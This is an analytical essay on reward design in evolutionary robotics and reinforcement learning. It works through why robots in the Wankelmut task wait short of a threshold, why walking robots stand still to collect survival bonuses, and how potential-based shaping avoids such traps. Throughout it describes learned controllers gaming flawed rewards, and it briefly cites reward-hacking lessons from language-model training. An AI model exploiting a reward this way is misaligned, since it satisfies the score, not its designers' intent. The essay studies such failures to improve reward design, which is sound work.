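The ANNs never reached high scores, but the best of them came closer to the intended behaviour. It started in the correct direction in both worlds, which a blind controller cannot do, and turned round once after reaching the top, but it did not turn again. A robot that does this scores 100 points, or 200 if it then reaches the lower threshold, while a blind sweeper in the 20-cell row scores about 1,200. Selection on this reward would strongly favour the sweeper over a controller that had learned half of the task.

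The CTRNNs' starting values may have made zigzagging easy to find. Schmickl and colleagues set the biases to give the "richest possible dynamics", following work by Randall Beer. Mathayomchan and Beer (2002) tested this kind of choice in *Center-Crossing Recurrent Neural Networks for the Evolution of Rhythmic Behavior*. When they started evolution from networks whose biases put each neuron in the responsive middle of its range, oscillating circuits evolved more often and sooner than from random networks. A steady rhythm was the goal in their task, simple walking, but in the Wankelmut task it earns a nearly maximum score without solving the problem.

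### Cumulative reward plus switch

The second combination kept the 100 points per switch and replaced the final-position reward with the cumulative reward, multiplied by 0.01. Over 250 steps, the cumulative reward can add no more than about 2.5 points, so one switch adds at least 40 times as much as waiting can.

The results were nearly the same as with the first combination. No controller settled into waiting at the threshold. The CTRNNs again zigzagged without reacting, and the ANNs again learned the first switch but not the switch back. The robots stopped waiting even though the per-step reward was still there, so a large enough reward for switching was enough to fix that problem.

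The weights help explain why the two combinations gave such similar results. The small rewards matter only until a candidate switches in both worlds. Suppose that 149 candidates have not switched and have earned 0.008 points each for their final positions, while one candidate has switched once in each world. That candidate has about 100 points and the others have about 1.2 between them, so it would be the parent of almost 99% of the next generation. From then on, the number of switches almost entirely determines selection, and both combinations are in effect the switch reward alone. Multiplying that reward by 100 changes nothing among candidates that all switch, because selection depends on the ratio of their scores, and 1,400 to 1,200 is the same ratio as 14 to 12.

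The combinations could help a search begin and could remove the incentive to wait, but they added no reward for reacting to the sensors. Schmickl and colleagues tried only one pair of weights for each combination, with the switch weighted 10,000 times as heavily as the other reward. It is therefore unclear whether a larger per-step reward, still too small to make waiting worthwhile, would have guided the ANNs through the second turn. They blame the failure on the networks' inability to develop separate modules for climbing, descending and switching, but one of the 2021 reviewers found too little evidence for this explanation.

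It is also hard to tell how much the small rewards helped the ANNs learn the first turn, because the paper shows only the first 56 steps of the path taken by the best controller from each set of 30 runs. That controller may have done well because of the reward or by luck.

### Shorter episodes and a third world

Schmickl and colleagues tried once more to force the controllers to use their sensors, keeping the cumulative-plus-switch reward but cutting the episode from 250 steps to 56. In the 20-cell row, a wrong start matters much more in the shorter episode. The corrected hand-written program makes three switches in 56 steps in either world, while the blind sweeper makes three in one world and two in the other. A reactive controller would then be 50% more likely than a blind one to become a parent, instead of 17%.

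Even so, the outcome hardly changed. The CTRNNs scored higher than the ANNs, with fast oscillations that did not depend on the sensors. The best ANN had lost some of the behaviour the ANNs showed in the longer episodes. In one world it started in the wrong direction and then went back and forth. In the other it crept towards the threshold and did not turn back.

The final test used a world new to the controllers, with the highest quality in the middle of the row and a low point at each end. Each controller ran twice, once from the left end and once from the right. A reactive controller would climb to the middle, go back down, and repeat this from either starting point. Some evolved controllers went back and forth between the middle and one end, but none could do it from both starting points.

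## Why did the per-step reward pay for not finishing the task?

A robot that waited just short of the threshold received a high reward because reaching the threshold reverses the reward's sign. Completing the first climb therefore puts the robot in a position with one of the lowest rewards in the row.

The following calculation illustrates the size of this effect, again with an assumed row length, here 20 cells, and assumed thresholds, here +0.9 and −0.9. The robot starts in the middle of the row, and an episode lasts 250 steps. In each step the robot moves and collects its reward, and then the goal flips if the robot has reached a threshold.

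A cell k places uphill from the middle has a quality of erf(0.2k), where k is negative for downhill cells.

| Cells from the middle (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | 0.223 | 0.428 | 0.604 | 0.742 | 0.843 | 0.910 |

The goal flips at the sixth cell, so the best place to wait is the fifth. A robot that goes there and stays earns about 2.0 points in its first four steps and 0.8427 in each of the other 246:

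2.0 + 246 × 0.8427 = 209.3

A robot that does the task earns 3.75 points on its first climb, which takes six steps. The goal then flips to downhill, and the robot needs 12 steps to reach the lower threshold. It loses 0.843, 0.742, 0.604, 0.428 and 0.223 points on the way back to the middle. On the other side it earns the same five amounts back, plus 0.910 for the last cell, so the whole crossing brings in only 0.910 points. The robot has time for 20 crossings. In the last four steps, it starts another one and loses 2.62 points:

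3.75 + 20 × 0.910 − 2.62 = 19.3

The robot that does the task makes 21 correct switches but scores less than a tenth as many points as the robot that waits. Even a robot that moves one cell uphill and stops scores 55.7 points, almost three times as many as the robot that does the task.

The cumulative reward depends on where the robot is, not on whether it is getting closer to the next switch. A robot that has just turned round at the top is making progress, but it loses points until it reaches the middle. (Potential functions, the subject of a later section, base the reward on changes in position instead.)

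Waiting is also simpler than shuttling between the thresholds, because the robot can decide where to stop from its sensor readings alone, while shuttling also requires memory. The robot could even hop back and forth between the fourth and fifth cells and still earn about 197 points.

### How much must a switch be worth?

The return is now the cumulative reward plus w points for each correct switch. The table compares four behaviours. In the second, the robot switches once at the top, walks down, and waits one cell short of the lower threshold. In the fourth, it switches once and stays where it is.

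| Behaviour | Switches | w = 0 | w = 5 | w = 20 | w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits below the upper threshold | 0 | 209 | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| Switches once, walks down, waits | 1 | 200 | 205 | 220 | 700 |
| Shuttles for the whole episode | 21 | 19 | 124 | 439 | 10,519 |
| Switches once and stays there | 1 | −218 | −213 | −198 | 282 |

Shuttling scores more than waiting once w exceeds 190/21, or about 9.0, because its 21 switches then make up the 190-point difference. For a robot that switches once and then waits again, the threshold is about 9.2, because it earns only 0.910 points during the 12 steps of the crossing, instead of the 12 × 0.8427 = 10.1 it would have earned by waiting. This loss is the same for every full crossing, however long the episode.

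The robot that switches and stays at the top needs a much larger reward, about 428 points. It loses 0.91 points per step while the waiting robot gains 0.84, so it falls behind by 1.75 points per step until the episode ends. The penalty for an incomplete solution therefore grows with the length of the episode. Making up for it would take a switch reward of about 88 points in an episode of 56 steps and about 866 in one of 500.

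These figures depend only slightly on the assumed thresholds. With thresholds of ±0.95, waiting earns 226 points, while shuttling earns 17 and makes 18 switches. The switch reward must then exceed about 12 for shuttling to beat waiting, and about 453 for switching once and staying to beat it.

When Schmickl and colleagues combined the two rewards, they set w to 10,000, more than 20 times the largest of these thresholds. With this weight, even the robot that switches once and stays at the top far outscores one that waits. Waiting disappeared in the experiment, as the calculation predicts. The incentive to wait therefore cannot explain why the intended behaviour still failed to evolve.

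This result partly contradicts an argument in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models. *What Broke & Why* argues that when a reward is a sum of separate parts, changing their weights only moves the exploit somewhere else, because some points are always available without a correct answer. In the Wankelmut task, a robot can earn points for waiting at every weight, but they matter only if they add up to more than it can earn by doing the task. Changing the weights was enough to make waiting earn less. The argument does hold for the networks that zigzagged without using their sensors, since they collected nearly as many switch points as a correct controller and changing the weights did not help.

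### A wrong optimum is not a local optimum

Schmickl and colleagues call waiting at the threshold a local optimum, but the calculation suggests that this is the wrong term when the cumulative reward is used alone (w = 0). A search stuck at a local optimum has missed something better, and here no behaviour scores noticeably higher than waiting. Waiting is a wrong optimum, meaning that it scores higher than the intended behaviour. A robot with a perfect clock could gain 0.07 points by waiting for 249 steps and crossing the threshold on the last one, because it would collect the reward before the goal flips.

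The difference matters because a better search may escape a local optimum, but if the reward's best-scoring behavior is the wrong one, a better search will only find it sooner. Schmickl and colleagues suggest that an exhaustive search through small programs might solve the Wankelmut task, since the hand-written solution is so short. But if that search used the cumulative reward, it would reject the hand-written solution and choose a program that waits.

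Waiting can become a local optimum when w is between about 9 and 428. Shuttling scores highest in this range, but a robot that learns to cross the threshold before it learns to turn round scores less than one that waits. Selection would remove the robot that only crosses, even though learning to cross may be a necessary step towards shuttling.

Within that range, a larger switch reward w makes the trap easier to escape, because evolution has more room to find a slow turn first and then make it faster. A robot loses another 1.75 points for each step it lingers at the top before walking down. It can linger for six steps with w = 20, or 51 steps with w = 100, and still beat a robot that waits below the threshold. Whether waiting is a local optimum also depends on the network. If one small change to its weights makes the robot both cross and turn promptly, the search can escape.

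Above 428, a robot that crosses once and stays beats one that waits, so selection no longer removes it. But the next improvement may still be hard to find. The best of the simple neural networks turned round once and never turned back, even though each further switch would have greatly increased their score at the weight used.

The robot stuck against a wall on its way to the lamp is a clearer example of a local optimum. *New Pathways in Coevolutionary Computation* (2024) reports the same failure in a maze, where evolution selected robots only by their distance from the goal. Reaching the goal correctly earned the highest possible score.

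### The same behaviour can have either cause

Watching a robot is not enough to tell the two problems apart. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching tool for reinforcement learning. An agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, earning 10 points for reaching the goal and losing 0.1 for each ordinary step. If it falls into a pit, the episode ends and it normally loses 10 points. Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5 and then to +20, and the agent dived into pits both times.

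Whether the agent was wrong to enter a pit depends on the pit's reward. The goal is eight moves from the start and the nearest pit is four, and each move of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 5%. From the start, the best route to the goal is worth 6.38 points. A pit with a reward of +5 is worth only 4.00, so entering it was a mistake, which Jueng attributes to too little exploration. A pit with a reward of +20 is worth 16.86, so entering it was the best choice. The two routes are equally good when the pit's reward is about 7.77.

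On a grid this small, a computer can calculate the best behaviour exactly. In larger tasks, engineers can still compare the return of the behaviour they got with that of the behaviour they wanted. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend taking an episode with the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and checking which version scores higher. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

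Knox and colleagues applied a similar comparison to published rewards for self-driving cars, without training a controller. They compared an imaginary car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

In the Wankelmut experiment, Schmickl and colleagues used the score of their hand-written program as a reference. The evolved controllers scored higher than that program under the cumulative reward. This result alone showed that the reward was flawed, since a search stuck in a local optimum ends up with a lower score than the correct solution.

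In another experiment, they started evolution from one of their hand-built networks under each of the four reward schemes. This could have tested directly whether waiting is a wrong optimum. If it is, evolution under the cumulative reward should tend to abandon the correct behaviour even when it starts there. *Sooner than Expected* reports that the hand-built network evolved into an optimal one, but its text does not discuss the four schemes separately. One of the reviewers of the 2021 version complained about this omission.

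### Hovering outside a dock

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated spacecraft docking. It studied a training method called Constraints as Terminations, which cuts the value of all future rewards whenever a craft exceeds a safety limit. A craft within half a metre of its target had to stay below five centimetres per second. Almost any approach therefore risked a penalty, while a craft just outside that distance could collect nearly the full reward for being close. On a simulated small satellite, the trained controller entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task.

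Arora and colleagues calculated that if breaking the limit in the dock cuts future rewards by 30% at every step, hovering outside is the better choice once it earns more than 2.3% of the per-step reward for being docked. The controller completed 79.4% of episodes when they gave it a separate success signal that the safety penalty did not reduce.

They describe hovering as a local optimum, as Schmickl and colleagues describe waiting. But in the simplest version of their model, hovering earns a reward at every step, while entering the dock ends the episode and earns nothing. Hovering is a wrong optimum in that model because the reward itself favors it over docking, so a better search would not lead the craft into the dock.

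Knox and colleagues discuss a case where the term "local optimum" does fit. If the penalty for a collision is high, a car that is still learning may get stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". A parked car would score less than a skilled driver but more than a beginner who crashes. The Wankelmut task has the same pattern when w is between 9 and 428. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better controller, which would not help if staying parked were the best behaviour under the reward.

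### Who is to blame for a "cheap trick"?

One reviewer objected to the phrase "cheap trick" and blamed the experimental design. The reviewer also argued that such results can outperform human designs and that researchers should study them rather than prevent them.

Knox and colleagues say that terms such as "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) keeps the term but likewise says that a reward-hacking agent is often optimising exactly the objective its designers specified.

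The dispute is partly about the two roles of a fitness function, which defines the goal and also guides the search (Doncieux, 2014, *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*). *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Doncieux and Jean-Baptiste Mouret, distinguishes "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which are meant only to help the search find one. Schmickl and colleagues wanted the cumulative reward to help the search start. When it was used alone, it also defined the goal, and waiting earned more reward than shuttling did.

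The per-step reward was also a poor guide for the search. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, notes that fitness has to rise on average between the first random candidates and the expected solution. In the worked example, a robot that stays in the middle scores 0 and one that waits at the threshold scores 209, but one that does the task scores 19.

The reviewer was therefore right about waiting, but the objection does not explain every failure in the experiment. Because a switch was weighted 10,000 times as heavily as the cumulative reward, a correct controller would have scored far more than the simple networks that turned round only once. The reward ranked those behaviours correctly, so the fault there lay with the search or the networks.

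*AI Finds A Way* distinguishes flawed rewards from training environments that leave room for unintended shortcuts, and describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. Waiting exploited the reward, so the remedy was to change the reward. The blind zigzagging exploited the training environment. Schmickl and colleagues mirrored the row during evolution but never varied its length, so a fixed timetable worked almost as well as using the sensors. Varying the length would have made any single timetable waste steps in short rows and turn too early in long ones.

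## Does the same per-step reward trap every learning algorithm?

Schmickl and colleagues tested their rewards with only a simple genetic algorithm, so their experiment cannot show whether a reinforcement learner would also have waited at the threshold. Simulated walking is a better test, because researchers have trained the same robots with both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. Many walking tasks give a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every time step in which the robot has not fallen. Designers add it because a robot has to stay upright to walk. Its effect depends heavily on the algorithm. Several evolved robots stood still and collected the bonus, while robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, often could not learn to walk without it.

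### Standing still for 5,000 points

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht encountered the problem while testing a form of random search closely related to the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. Their tests used a standard set of robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The hardest, Humanoid, gives 5 points for each step the robot stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

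A humanoid that stands still for all thousand steps of an episode earns 5,000 points in per-step bonuses, minus a small penalty for motor effort. These bonuses led the random search to controllers that stood still. Mania and colleagues then subtracted the bonus during training but kept it in the final tests so that their scores were comparable with other researchers'. The search then found controllers that averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest published score for the task at the time.

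Standing still is a local optimum for the humanoid, since walking can earn more than twice as much under the same reward, whereas waiting in the Wankelmut task is a wrong optimum. A walking humanoid keeps its survival bonus while it stays up, but one that is still learning to walk soon falls and loses it.

The documentation page for the current version, the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, gives the full formula. Each step pays 5 points for staying up and 1.25 points for every metre per second of forward speed, minus penalties for effort and impact. A step lasts 0.015 seconds, so a full episode lasts 15 seconds. Without the penalties, four behaviours would score as follows:

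| Behaviour | Return with the bonus | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 |
| Lunges at 1 m/s and falls after 50 steps | 313 | 63 |
| Walks at 1 m/s and falls after 700 steps | 4,375 | 875 |
| Walks at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 6,250 | 1,250 |

With the bonus, a robot walking at this speed must stay up for more than 800 steps to beat one that stands still. Without the bonus, even a lunge scores higher than standing. If a robot earns b points per step for staying up and f points per step for moving, it must stay up for more than b/(b + f) of the episode to outscore standing still. A larger bonus raises that fraction, so a search has to find better walkers before walking outscores standing. Mania and colleagues likewise say that the bonus discourages a search from trying controllers that fall early, although the search needs to try them to discover walking.

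The bonus also made published scores hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues had counted 2,500 points on Humanoid as success, which a motionless robot would reach halfway through an episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used a threshold of 5,280, and Mania and colleagues raised it to 6,000.

Even without the bonus, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved along in a swirl when Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 different random seeds.

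### Rewards that suit one algorithm and not another

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, compared the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues with PPO on five walking robots in PyBullet, a free simulator. They ran each method ten times on each robot. The simulator's standard reward, designed for reinforcement learning, adds up six components:

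| Component | Humanoid | Other four robots |
|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the target | +1 × speed | +1 × speed |
| Survival bonus per step | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Electricity use | −8.5 × use | −2.0 × use |
| Motor effort | −0.425 × effort | −0.1 × effort |
| Each joint at its limit | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Falling | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Evolution earned higher returns than PPO on every robot except the humanoid, but the evolved robots barely travelled. In most runs they held a still posture, which collected the bonus and kept the penalties low. The evolved humanoid moved on the spot to delay its fall. The robots trained with PPO walked towards the target much better, even on the four tasks where their returns were lower.

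Pagliuca and colleagues then designed new rewards for evolution, adding a component only when something went wrong. Speed alone was enough for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2D, a two-legged robot that cannot tip sideways. HalfCheetah, a running robot, sometimes left some joints unused until the researchers added the penalty for joints at their limits. The four-legged Ant sometimes slid forward and fell, or did not move, so they also gave it a tiny survival bonus and a tiny effort penalty.

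The humanoid's reward needed the most work. The robot learned to push its joints past their limits, which made the simulator apply an opposing force, and then to reverse its motors so that both forces acted in the same direction. This launched it towards the target in a physically impossible leap, after which it fell. Pagliuca and colleagues penalised this behaviour, restored a sizeable survival bonus, and penalised the robot for facing away from its target.

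With these rewards, evolution produced good walkers in most or all runs. PPO did much worse with them than with the original rewards, except on the humanoid:

| Robot | Original bonus | Redesigned bonus | PPO with the redesigned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.0 | none | never started to improve |
| Walker2D | 1.0 | none | never started to improve |
| HalfCheetah | 1.0 | none | improved, then got worse |
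| Ant | 1.0 | 0.01 | improved, then got worse |
| Humanoid | 2.0 | 0.75 | no comparable drop |

Only the humanoid's redesigned reward kept a large bonus, which fits Pagliuca and colleagues' conclusion that PPO needs one to start learning and to keep learning stably. But they changed several components at once, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the penalties.

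A per-step bonus does not always lead evolution to a robot that stands still. In the same paper, the same evolution strategy averaged 3,284 points on the MuJoCo version of Hopper, whose standard reward includes a bonus of one point per step. A motionless robot could have earned no more than 1,000. The two versions differ in their physics and penalties, and the MuJoCo controllers chose from ten fixed levels of motor force, so it is hard to tell why evolution learned to move in only one of them.

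### Changing only the bonus

Milano and Nolfi ran a cleaner test in 2022, training robots with and without the incentive to stay upright. They compared the same evolution strategy with PPO and two other reinforcement learners, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic). Both of these store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, whereas PPO learns only from recent episodes. Each combination had ten runs, and Milano and Nolfi measured how far the best controller from each run travelled. On Hopper and Walker2D, the four algorithms responded differently:

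| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | walked | stood still |
| PPO | fell after a few steps | did better |
| TD3 | failed on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | did better |
| SAC | walked in most runs | travelled about as far on average, with less variation between runs |

In the third task, Bipedal Hardcore, a two-legged robot had to cross difficult terrain. All four algorithms learned to walk there without the bonus, but travelled less far with it. The bonus therefore helped where an algorithm could not learn to walk without it, and otherwise did harm. (One summary sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this, stating that the bonus harms agents that cannot walk without it.) The bonus may have had both effects on SAC in Hopper and Walker2D. Milano and Nolfi suggest that it rescued runs that would have failed and held back some that would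 have done well.

PPO needed the bonus on two tasks but did better without it on a third, and SAC mostly worked with or without it. So it is hard to say whether such a bonus is good or bad for reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the bonus matters too. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained Walker2D with TD3 and bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, ten times each. They scored every controller without the bonus, so that a larger bonus could not inflate the score. The standard bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the robot fell forward and did not discover a basic walk. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

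Standing still was again a local optimum. In another experiment, TD3 controllers averaged about 2,459 points on Walker2D from the ordinary starting position, while a robot that stood still could earn at most 1,000 from the standard bonus of 1 point per step. Raising the bonus to 5 points per step would give each robot as many as 4,000 more points, provided that neither fell. Walking would still score higher, but a robot that fell early in the episode would lose five times as many bonus points.

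A single reinforcement learner can therefore fail in either direction on the same robot, so there is no simple rule that evolution exploits a survival bonus while reinforcement learning benefits from it.

### Can noisy actions explain the difference?

Mania and colleagues guessed that designers had added survival bonuses to help controllers with random actions, since such controllers never stop moving. Pagliuca and colleagues developed this into a hypothesis. An evolved controller can be deterministic, meaning it always acts the same way in the same situation. In their runs, evolution added only slight random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.01. PPO relies on random actions to explore, and its noise is much larger, especially early in training.

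A deterministic controller can find a stable posture and hold it with constant motor outputs. PPO's noise keeps disturbing the posture, so the robot has to learn to correct its balance, which it also needs for walking. Because of this noise, PPO may be unable to learn to walk until it has learned not to fall, which the per-step bonus rewards, whereas a deterministic controller can learn to walk directly.

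Two of Milano and Nolfi's other experiments support parts of this account. On the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, the evolution strategy moved the player to one spot and kept it there. This worked very well in Centipede, where evolution beat PPO, but in Breakout it was a local optimum and PPO did better. PPO's random actions kept it from holding an exact position, so it had to learn to reach the ball from different places.

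They also added noise to the evolved controllers for Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. A little noise improved the results for Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference for Walker2D. Evolution did worse on all three when the controllers were as noisy as PPO's, so large noise makes these tasks harder for evolution too. The experiment measured performance but did not test whether noise would stop an evolved robot from standing still to collect a bonus.

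The difference between deterministic and random controllers doesn't easily explain the results for TD3 and SAC. TD3 trains a deterministic controller, but it failed on Walker2D without the bonus and improved with it. If determinism were decisive, TD3 should have walked without the bonus and stood still with it, as evolution did. SAC usually learned to walk without the bonus, although it trains a controller with random actions and rewards it for keeping them varied. If random actions created the need for the bonus, SAC should have needed it as much as PPO did.

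The explanation partly holds if we count the noise during training, regardless of how the finished controller acts. TD3 normally adds random noise to its actions while it gathers experience. Reda and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the noise in Pagliuca and colleagues' evolved controllers, which could explain why TD3 needed a bonus. But with the same noise, TD3 stood still when the bonus was 5, and the explanation still fails for SAC.

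Milano and Nolfi concluded that the algorithms must also differ in how well they explore, whether or not their controllers are deterministic. SAC's reward for varied actions may have helped it find a way of walking that TD3 missed.

Whether an algorithm varies parameters or actions may matter as much as how much it varies them. Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, tried three other evolution strategies, and all three ran into the problem of standing still. They report that the reinforcement learners they tested, including PPO and SAC, did not get stuck. Following Mania and colleagues, they point to the difference between varying parameters and varying actions. A bad parameter affects the robot at every step until it falls and loses the rest of its bonus, whereas a bad action lasts one step and the controller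 may be able to recover.

Discounting may also contribute. As Salimans and colleagues note, an evolution strategy can add up an episode's rewards without discounting them, whereas Reda and colleagues' TD3 discounted rewards by 1% for each step of delay. On Humanoid, that discount would reduce the value of standing still for 1,000 steps from 5,000 points to about 500. A robot walking at 1 m/s would then need to stay up for only 161 steps to beat standing still, instead of just over 800. Discounting makes the trap much easier to escape in this calculation, but TD3 still fell into it with the bonus of 5, and none of these experiments varied discounting alone.

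How the controller moves the robot's joints also affects the risk that the robot gets stuck standing still. In most of their experiments, Reda and colleagues had the controller set the force of each motor. When they had it choose a target angle for each joint instead, with the same reward and algorithm, more robots got stuck standing, because one constant set of angles was enough to hold a posture. Walker2D had the most trouble. They dealt with this by first training the robot from a wide range of starting postures, then switching to the standard one after it had learned a basic gait.

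### The survival bonus in current training

Most of these comparisons date from 2018 to 2022, but Humanoid-v5, the current version of the task, still gives a default bonus of 5 points per step. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that earlier versions gave the bonus even on steps when the robot counted as fallen, and that limiting it to upright robots in v5 made learning faster. By default a fall ends the episode, so this correction should remove only one bonus per fall, and it does not change the reward for standing still.

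Mania and colleagues' fix is now a routine option for their random search method. SB3 Contrib, a library of learning algorithms, lets users of the method add a constant to the reward at every step to cancel the survival bonus. The published settings in Hugging Face's *ars-Hopper-v3 / config.yml* use −1 for Hopper, which cancels its bonus exactly. The benchmark still includes the bonus for other methods.

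Reinforcement learners for humanoid robots still use a per-step survival reward too. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from recorded human movement, gives a constant survival reward to discourage early falls and keep the total reward positive. A positive total matters when the reward contains many penalties. If a robot lost 0.2 points at every step, it would lose 200 points over an episode of 1,000 steps, but only 2 if it fell after ten steps. The robot would then score highest by falling at once, and a large enough survival reward prevents that.

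The opposite failure, falling forward, also persists in recent work. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a humanoid to reach a target. With a 32-layer network, it succeeded every time, but by lunging at full speed and collapsing on arrival. When success required staying at the target for 32 time steps, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and kept its balance. This change rewarded balance only at the target, so a robot could not collect the reward by standing still at the start.

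### Comparing algorithms on a shared reward

If algorithms need different rewards, comparing them on a single reward partly measures which algorithm that reward suits. But if each algorithm gets its own reward, one may win because its reward was designed better. Wong and colleagues removed the survival bonus for evolution but kept it for the reinforcement learners. Their results on MuJoCo's Swimmer and HalfCheetah are easier to interpret because those tasks never had a survival bonus. Evolution did best on Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, SAC did best, but evolution with a simple one-layer controller still beat PPO with a larger network.

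The same reward can also produce different behavior in two reinforcement learning algorithms. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot with PPO and with FastTD3, a faster version of TD3. With a reward tuned for PPO, the robot walked naturally when trained by PPO, but when trained by FastTD3 it moved its arms too abruptly for the controller to be usable on a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed FastTD3's walk, but with them PPO trained slowly and produced a walk too slow to be useful. Seo and colleagues suspect that researchers had tuned the existing rewards for PPO, and they warn that a high return may not mean that a controller is useful in practice.

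A reward based on copying a movement seems to cause fewer problems of this kind. Standing still copies a run poorly, although it comes closer to some other movements. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) used one reward and one settings file to train a humanoid with PPO, SAC and TD3 on 13 recorded movements, including walking, running and squatting. Over 65 runs each, PPO averaged a return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. All three kept the humanoid going for about 900 to 925 of the 1,000 steps, so the differences in return came mostly from how well it copied the movements rather than how long it lasted.

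None of these newer studies switches only the survival bonus on and off, as Milano and Nolfi did. One of them does describe a per-step reward that caused more trouble for PPO than for evolution. Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026), in *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, trained a four-legged robot with PPO and with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which parameter changes work well together. With a reward for speed alone, the two did about equally well. They then adapted the reward from Gymnasium's Ant, a similar robot that reinforcement-learning researchers often use. At each step, it paid

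forward speed − 0.5 × size of the motor signals − 0.0005 × size of the contact forces

PPO now did significantly worse than evolution, although the reward came from a reinforcement-learning benchmark. Godin-Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for large movements, which made the first steps of learning harder. A robot moving at half a metre per second with all eight motor signals at 40% of their maximum would lose about 0.07 points per step, even before the contact penalty. It would lose nothing with its motor signals at zero. PPO's early random actions produce large motor signals but little forward movement, so PPO can easily raise its reward by reducing those signals.

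Their version left out Ant's survival bonus, but this omission probably does not explain PPO's result. They reset the robot every 200 steps and do not mention ending episodes early when it fell, so a constant bonus would have added the same amount to every episode. The evolved controllers that did best with this reward were single-layer networks and rhythm generators. The rhythm generators started with an advantage because they produce a repeating movement with almost any parameters.

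## Which per-step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Per-step rewards can make waiting or standing still earn more reward than the intended behaviour, but one family of them cannot change which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes this family, called potential-based shaping. It gives every situation a score, rewards the agent when the score rises, and takes the reward back when it falls.

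### A bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives the classic example of a per-step reward going wrong. The learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

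Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal one kilometre away, with no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets about 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and moves the same distance away on the other half. Each lap earns about 40 points, so 25 laps earn about as much as riding to the goal, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more.

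Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, reduces the problem to four places in a row with a goal at the end. Each move costs one point, except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. A designer who wants faster learning might add three points for every other move towards the goal. Alternatively, the designer could give the four places scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal 9 as well, and pay out the changes in score:

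| Reward | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Three points for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Changes in score | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

When moving forward earns three points, every detour raises the total by one point, so the bicycle does best by putting off the goal for as long as possible. When the reward is based on changes in score, a move forward still earns a net two points, but a detour lowers the total by two points, as it did originally.

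### The formula and its guarantee

The score is the potential function, Φ. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the learner applies to later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the shaping rewards of an episode with N steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

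Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). The per-step rewards around a loop that ends where it began therefore add up to zero.

With discounting, the sum becomes γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and single moves within a loop can earn a positive amount. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and γ = 0.9. A bicycle that stands still ten metres away earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 over an endless episode. A bicycle that rides to the goal and stays there also collects a discounted total of 10 shaping points, so standing still earns no extra shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that loops generate no shaping reward by noting that they may generate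 some, but that no policy can raise its return by looping.

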